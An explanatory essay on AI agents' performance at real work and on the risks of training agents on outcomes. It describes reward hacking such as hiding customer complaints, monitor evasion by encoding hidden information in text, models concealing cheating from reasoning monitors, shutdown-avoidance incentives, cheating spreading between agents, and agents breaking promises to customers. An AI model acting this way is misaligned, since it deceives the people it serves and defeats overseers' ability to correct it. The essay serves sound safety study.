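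OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than their agents at choosing promising research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, though they may not be neutral about this. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some pre-training researchers said they had developed certain solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

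On judgement-based work, then, agents can produce useful drafts, but someone who understands the subject still needs to decide which of them to use.

### Real work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The results vary widely by type of work. In the table below, communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are specific tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for the broad categories, which cover August to October.

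| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

These rates can't show exactly how much the models have improved, because researchers may give an agent harder jobs as it gets better. TechRadar also reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

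Even so, OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. In separate questions, OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of computing power.

Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work and applied a stricter standard, the one it has for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models met it. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

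### Why these results don't contradict each other

An agent can have a time horizon of over ten hours on METR's tasks, finish about half of the three-hour tasks at OpenAI, and still not be good enough for a job at Epoch. One reason is that METR times people who are new to each task, so an experienced employee might finish its ten-hour tasks much faster.

METR also found in follow-up research that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. For example, a new checkout page might pass every test but be so confusing that customers give up.

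Agents are also much better at some kinds of digital work than others. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, partly because models are bad at perceiving what's on the screen. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon on software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of clicking through a supplier's website. The ratio comes from older models, so the gap may be smaller now.

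Employers also expect more than a 50% success rate, and OpenAI's figures show how much difference that makes. Its two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, which is one doubling apart. For October, the slope of METR's logistic curve would then be

$$\beta = \log\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \log\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

Extending the curve to other success rates gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's own work:

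| Month | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The same agents can therefore be described as able to do two-hour tasks at a 50% success rate or quarter-hour tasks at 80%. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend a curve based on only two points to much shorter tasks. But the gap between the two horizons is plausible, because real tasks of the same length probably vary more in difficulty than METR's do. Success would then fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and agents would reach 80% only on very short tasks.

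### Do time horizons exaggerate?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 times his Google estimate and 33 times his OpenAI estimate.

Those extrapolations rely on a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They are not METR's own measurements. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. According to Naam, METR's use of people who are new to a task was already thought to explain up to a tenfold gap. The remaining gap is not very surprising, because office work is much messier.

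Naam's claim about the rate of improvement is more important. If the time horizon at OpenAI doubled every 3.6 months, it would close a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. But he finds that the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October, and at that rate closing the gap would take nearly eight years. The rough figures above are consistent with this, since the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

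Researchers may now be delegating harder jobs, which could hide some of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from OpenAI's data. Until somebody tests successive models on the same set of real office tasks, Naam's argument is still a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict when agents will do most office work reliably.

Nathan Witkin criticizes METR's original set of 170 tasks more broadly. Most of the tasks came from one collection, and about 34% of the tasks in that collection have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. He estimates that METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, mostly from people in its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. No model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

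Some of these problems affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. METR's chart would then be only about 3.6 months ahead of the true values. METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, as Witkin mentions, and Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at about the same rate on messier tasks as on tidier ones. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 models with an enlarged set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This is only a modest check, because many of the tasks were the same.

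The objection about public solutions is harder to dismiss, since they could help newer models more than older ones. Still, the benchmark is good evidence that agents have become much better at self-contained software work, so Witkin goes too far when he says we can learn almost nothing from it about whether AI might replace many workers. METR itself says, though, that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

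Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with generative AI. He is right about jobs like paying suppliers, but not about drafting code that someone will test.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and video games. Each of its 240 projects includes the client's instructions, the files the freelancer received and the freelancer's finished work. People compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than about 11 hours.

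In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The most common failures were poor quality and missing parts, such as a video that was far too short. Some files would not open.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports considerably better results since then. One project requires a floor plan, 3D model and picture of a bathroom. Newer AI models produce more accurate plans and more detailed 3D models, and Claude Fable 5 did best among them. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

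A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted that work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges were still necessary. Delegating such work therefore requires more time for review, because checking a 3D model takes much longer than running software tests.

### Running a business for weeks or months

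Of these tests, Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, is most like the shop. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. In the original version, from February 2025, the agent started with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried the task once.

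The average doesn't show how badly some runs went. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so a longer memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

Vending-Bench 2 extends the task to a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's result. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better than both. But even in a successful run, the final balance is an incomplete measure of performance. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and a real customer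 might have posted an angry review or gone to court.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It turned down $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Staff also talked it into discounts. Its funds fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

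In the next phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools and another agent as their manager. They mostly stopped losing money, and the project expanded to New York and London. Anthropic found that fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, helped a lot. The manager was less useful, since it usually approved customers' requests for generous treatment. The agents were still naive. One was ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions until someone pointed out that American law bans such contracts.

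Office staff who enjoy tricking an AI may be harder to deal with than ordinary customers, but they are also more forgiving. The trials did not require the agent to handle taxes, injured workers or lawsuits.

It is much easier to show that an agent can plan a business than that it can run one. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about parks and water projects that cities were planning. It read public agendas from 201 local governments, wrote the first issues and proposed prices and a marketing plan. The work is impressive, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the newsletter or how the agent would respond if nobody did.

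Agents therefore fall furthest short of the level that consequential work demands when they are responsible for something over a long period. An agent could reasonably run the mug shop for a few weeks with spending limits and regular checks. Neither Vending-Bench nor Project Vend shows that a shopkeeper could safely leave an agent in charge for a year.

### How much is due to learning from outcomes?

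The leading models in these tests are all hybrids, trained on both human data and outcomes, so neither alone explains their scores. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning on answers that programs can check. METR's results fit this explanation, since the models did well on software tasks and worse at judging philosophy.

OpenAI's results fit less neatly with the idea that agents do better when programs can check their work. Its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, which are hard to score automatically, but at only 43% of work on research infrastructure, where programs can check much of the result. Human writing contains a huge number of clear explanations, and many requests for one may be fairly easy. Code for a company's own systems has to fit a lot of existing software that the model has never seen. So familiarity with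 the work may matter as much as whether a program can check it.

Better tools also explain some of the recent progress. Marcus attributes much of it to the software around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. In a small example from Project Vend, a rule to look up prices before making an offer improves an agent's decisions without changing its weights.

Learning from outcomes has probably contributed the most to progress on long software tasks, where an agent can practise thousands of times and get a clear result each time. Agents have probably learned little this way about running a business for a year, because a year's profit arrives too slowly to train them on.

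## How would the failures of such agents differ from an assistant's?

An assistant that learned by imitation usually fails in ways people would recognise. For example, it copies the shopkeepers' January price cuts, or doesn't know what to do about empty shelves. An agent trained on outcomes is less likely to keep making such mistakes, because it would learn from the bad results. It typically fails by finding an action that scores very well but that nobody wanted.

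That kind of failure is harder to notice than empty shelves, because a shopkeeper who sees record profits has no reason to look for a problem.

Assistants already have a mild version of this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that assistants trained on human ratings can learn to tell users what they want to hear. Training on outcomes gives an agent many more ways to get a reward without doing what its designers intended.

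### A high reward for the wrong thing

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. Suppose the shop agent's reward is the daily profit in the accounts, and 40 customers receive cracked mugs. Refunding them $12 each would cost $480. If the agent instead moves their complaints to a folder nobody reads, the recorded profit is $480 higher, and the policy gradient makes the agent more likely to do the same next time. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because training would reinforce the misfiling even if it happened by accident.

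A grounded reward doesn't prevent this. The profit is a real consequence of what the agent did, but it isn't everything the shopkeeper cares about.

### The right reward but the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Suppose the agent trained in 100 simulated shops where customers paid for postage and more orders always meant more profit, so it learned to pursue orders. In the real shop, each mug earns $4 before postage, and the shop pays $6 to send it. If the agent skilfully brings in 300 extra single-mug orders a week, the shop loses $600 a week on them.

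An agent's reward indicates which problem it has. The agent that hid the complaints got a high reward, while this one keeps going despite a low reward.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in 2022 with the platform game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

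Steven Byrnes, who works on making reinforcement-learning agents safe, writes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent that plans has to judge a plan by its value function, because the real reward comes only afterwards. The value function is least reliable for plans unlike anything the agent has tried.

With continual learning, an agent would see the postage losses and change its policy within weeks, while a frozen one might keep chasing orders. Byrnes is more worried about plans where a single mistake may be impossible to undo, such as an agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward.

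### Why a longer horizon matters

Suppose the agent earns $100 a day, and every evening there is a 1% chance that the shopkeeper switches it off for good. Over a horizon of $H$ days, its expected earnings are

$$100 \times \frac{1-0.99^H}{0.01}$$

If nobody could switch it off, it would earn $100H$ dollars.

| Horizon | Expected earnings | Earnings with no risk of shutdown | Value of removing the risk |
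|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 10 days | $956 | $1,000 | $44 |
| 100 days | $6,340 | $10,000 | $3,660 |
| 365 days | $9,745 | $36,500 | $26,755 |

An agent with a one-day horizon gains nothing by avoiding shutdown, but over a one-year horizon, avoiding it would be worth thousands of dollars to the agent. Staying on is a useful subgoal for earning profit, so the agent would have this incentive even if nobody gave it survival as a final goal. Spare money also becomes more useful over longer horizons, since it hardly helps an agent answer one email but helps with almost any plan for a year.

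The calculation assumes that profits after the shutdown don't count for the agent. If they did count, and the shopkeeper could run the shop equally well, the agent would lose nothing by being switched off. To avoid shutdown, the agent would also need to understand what the off switch does and have some way to influence its use. Still, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that capable agents are likely to develop subgoals such as self-preservation and gaining power, whatever goal they start with.

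Farquhar and colleagues showed in a small simulated world that an agent was more likely to cheat the longer its training horizon. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If the intended solution takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, which would earn 1.70 if it took 30 steps. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so only an agent trained to look far enough ahead has a reason to do it.

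### Cheating in language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps. In one, it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, not on how thorough they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had kept back.

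In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and almost never triggered the monitor.

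The researchers designed these tasks to reward cheating, so the results can't show how often models cheat in ordinary training. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used real programming tasks from the company's own training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning. After learning to cheat, the model also attempted sabotage and reasoned about harmful goals in other settings. This is stronger evidence that training on outcomes can cause misbehavior beyond the training tasks, although the researchers had made the cheats easier to find.

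### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking that rule. Vaid also told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task.

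In most experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. These results all come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with no earlier work to read | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

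The 33% came from one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planting one cheater in each network and leaving the work unlabelled. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when honest agents gave warnings, it was held to 12%. Warnings were much less useful after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

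The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a model trained on both human data and outcomes can resist this kind of pressure.

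The experiments are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem, but much weaker evidence about training on outcomes. The models' weights never changed, and Vaid had no version of the same model without reinforcement learning for comparison. He also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. Copying a teammate is closer to imitation than to trial and error, though the agents did respond to signs of success. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

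An agent that kept updating its weights might be worse, because it would get a reward for each accepted cheat. It is still unknown whether that would make the cheating permanent.

### Can people correct the reward as they go?

Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that don't think in human ways may be harder to understand. But they expect some safety benefits too. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour worries or upsets people and change it. It could also adapt when equipment breaks or society changes, which a fixed system may not do.

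Silver and Sutton also expect developers to correct bad rewards gradually. If an agent was told to make paperclips and began using up too many resources, its reward function would change in response to signs of human concern before the damage became catastrophic. In the shop, the shopkeeper might report being unhappy about the complaints, and the network that calculates the reward would then give less weight to profit and more to returning customers. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other, and say it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

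Byrnes agrees that powerful agents will probably learn from experience, but thinks this safety plan would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's daily steps could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward also includes the user's feedback, a capable agent can earn more by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback. He thinks letting a second network choose the mixture of signals doesn't help if the agent can exploit every available mixture.

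The agent has a reason to hide complaints from the shopkeeper however it treats future changes in its reward. If it judges plans by today's reward, a correction that reduces the weight on profit is an obstacle, and complaints could lead to that correction. If it instead tries to maximise whatever reward it will get later, it has a reason to keep the shopkeeper satisfied, and hiding complaints helps it do so.

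In a Google DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answered that the system would change its mixture of signals as soon as people showed distress. He said much more research was needed and did not claim to have the answers. His suggestion would work if people found out about the harm in time and the agent couldn't influence how they reacted.

For now, developers can usually turn an agent off, change its reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents are good enough at planning to anticipate it. In a 2025 comment, he thought AI companies would soon use this approach to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model. That now looks too optimistic, given how much cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

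Another commenter suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. Developers do have a commercial reason to remove cheats that spoil the work, but that doesn't help them remove cheats they can't detect.

Silver and Sutton's plan is reasonable for mistakes that are visible and reversible, such as losing $2 on each mug. Byrnes's worst cases require an agent far more capable than the one that sold metal cubes at a loss in Anthropic's office. But an agent needs very little skill to hide complaints. Silver and Sutton haven't described a reward that would remove the incentive to do so, and Byrnes says nobody has one yet, including him.

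### Rewarding approval instead of results

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that removes the agent's incentive to set up later rewards. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't affect the training of earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent therefore has an incentive to influence its current rewards, including the overseer's approval, but not later ones.

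In the programming task, the model trained with MONA got a lower reward than the ordinarily trained model but did better on the separate tests. In the loan task, its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality. In the box world, the agent did not interfere with the camera.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based the approval on loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model later made, the model learned to signal nationality again. MONA therefore relies on the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace.

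Training an agent with MONA makes it less able to find new strategies. Against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. A shop agent trained this way could learn to buy better photographs only if the overseer already thought that buying them was a good idea.

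MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing the expected answer to a test directly into the code. So agents could still learn the kind of cheat in Vaid's experiments. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, because the risks are still limited. They designed it for agents whose plans people can't reliably judge by looking at the results.

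### Restricting long-term agents, or building something else

Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their main reason was that safety tests may not work. A capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, while a test that gave it a real opportunity to cause harm would itself be dangerous.

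The calculation about shutdown supports Cohen and colleagues' focus on long horizons. But regulators would have to decide which agents count as sufficiently capable without the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust. A limit would also have a serious drawback if it covered useful agents, since the shopkeeper wants an agent that plans a year ahead.

Bengio and colleagues want developers to build Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own. It would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would get no reward for changing the world, and it could make predictions as if it didn't exist, so that it would have no reason to make them come true.

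Such a system could check an agent's proposed actions. Suppose the shop agent proposes to pay a new supplier $4,000, and Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that the account belongs to a fraudster. If the shopkeeper accepts at most a 0.1% chance, the payment does not go through. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to improve with more computing power, because the training objective has a single best solution.

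The Scientist AI paper is a research plan, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone can build the system. The system's estimates would matter most for unfamiliar actions, where it would have the least data. A system that only observes may also confuse cause and effect, as the imitator with the prize and the frog did. Scientist AI could design experiments to tell them apart, but people or agents would still have to carry them out. It seems more promising as a check on agents than as a replacement for an agent that has to run a shop.

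### Is it safer to start from human data?

Byrnes thinks the friendliness of current assistants is real, if limited, evidence of how they will behave. Pre-training directly turns examples of what people do into a tendency to do the same, and most people don't secretly want to harm those they help. An agent trained without human data would not have this starting point. It might learn to be polite to customers only because politeness increases a shop's earnings.

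Human data also gives an agent concepts that people can use to instruct it. The shopkeeper can tell an assistant not to defraud anyone without defining every kind of fraud. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects reward hacking to become a serious problem again because developers write the reward functions of reinforcement-learning agents in code, not ordinary language. That contrast is overstated for today's hybrids, which developers can also train with written rubrics, though rubrics don't prevent reward hacking either.

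People can also read the reasoning of a model trained on human text, although later training can make that reasoning less useful to read. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor caught a model cheating by reading its reasoning. When the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the reward and trained the model hard enough, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. The loan experiment also produced text that looked innocent but carried hidden information.

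Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human data has its own dangers, because a model can learn from people's writing to deceive others and try to protect itself. These faults would be more dangerous in a system that was more capable than any person and could run many copies of itself. Vaid suggests that his agents followed the group partly because they had learned from people, who also break rules more readily when others get away with it.

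Starting from human data probably makes today's agents safer, mainly because people can understand more of what the agents do. But this advantage can shrink as developers add more training on outcomes. To keep it, developers may have to avoid penalising suspicious reasoning during training, even though the penalty would make the model look safer.
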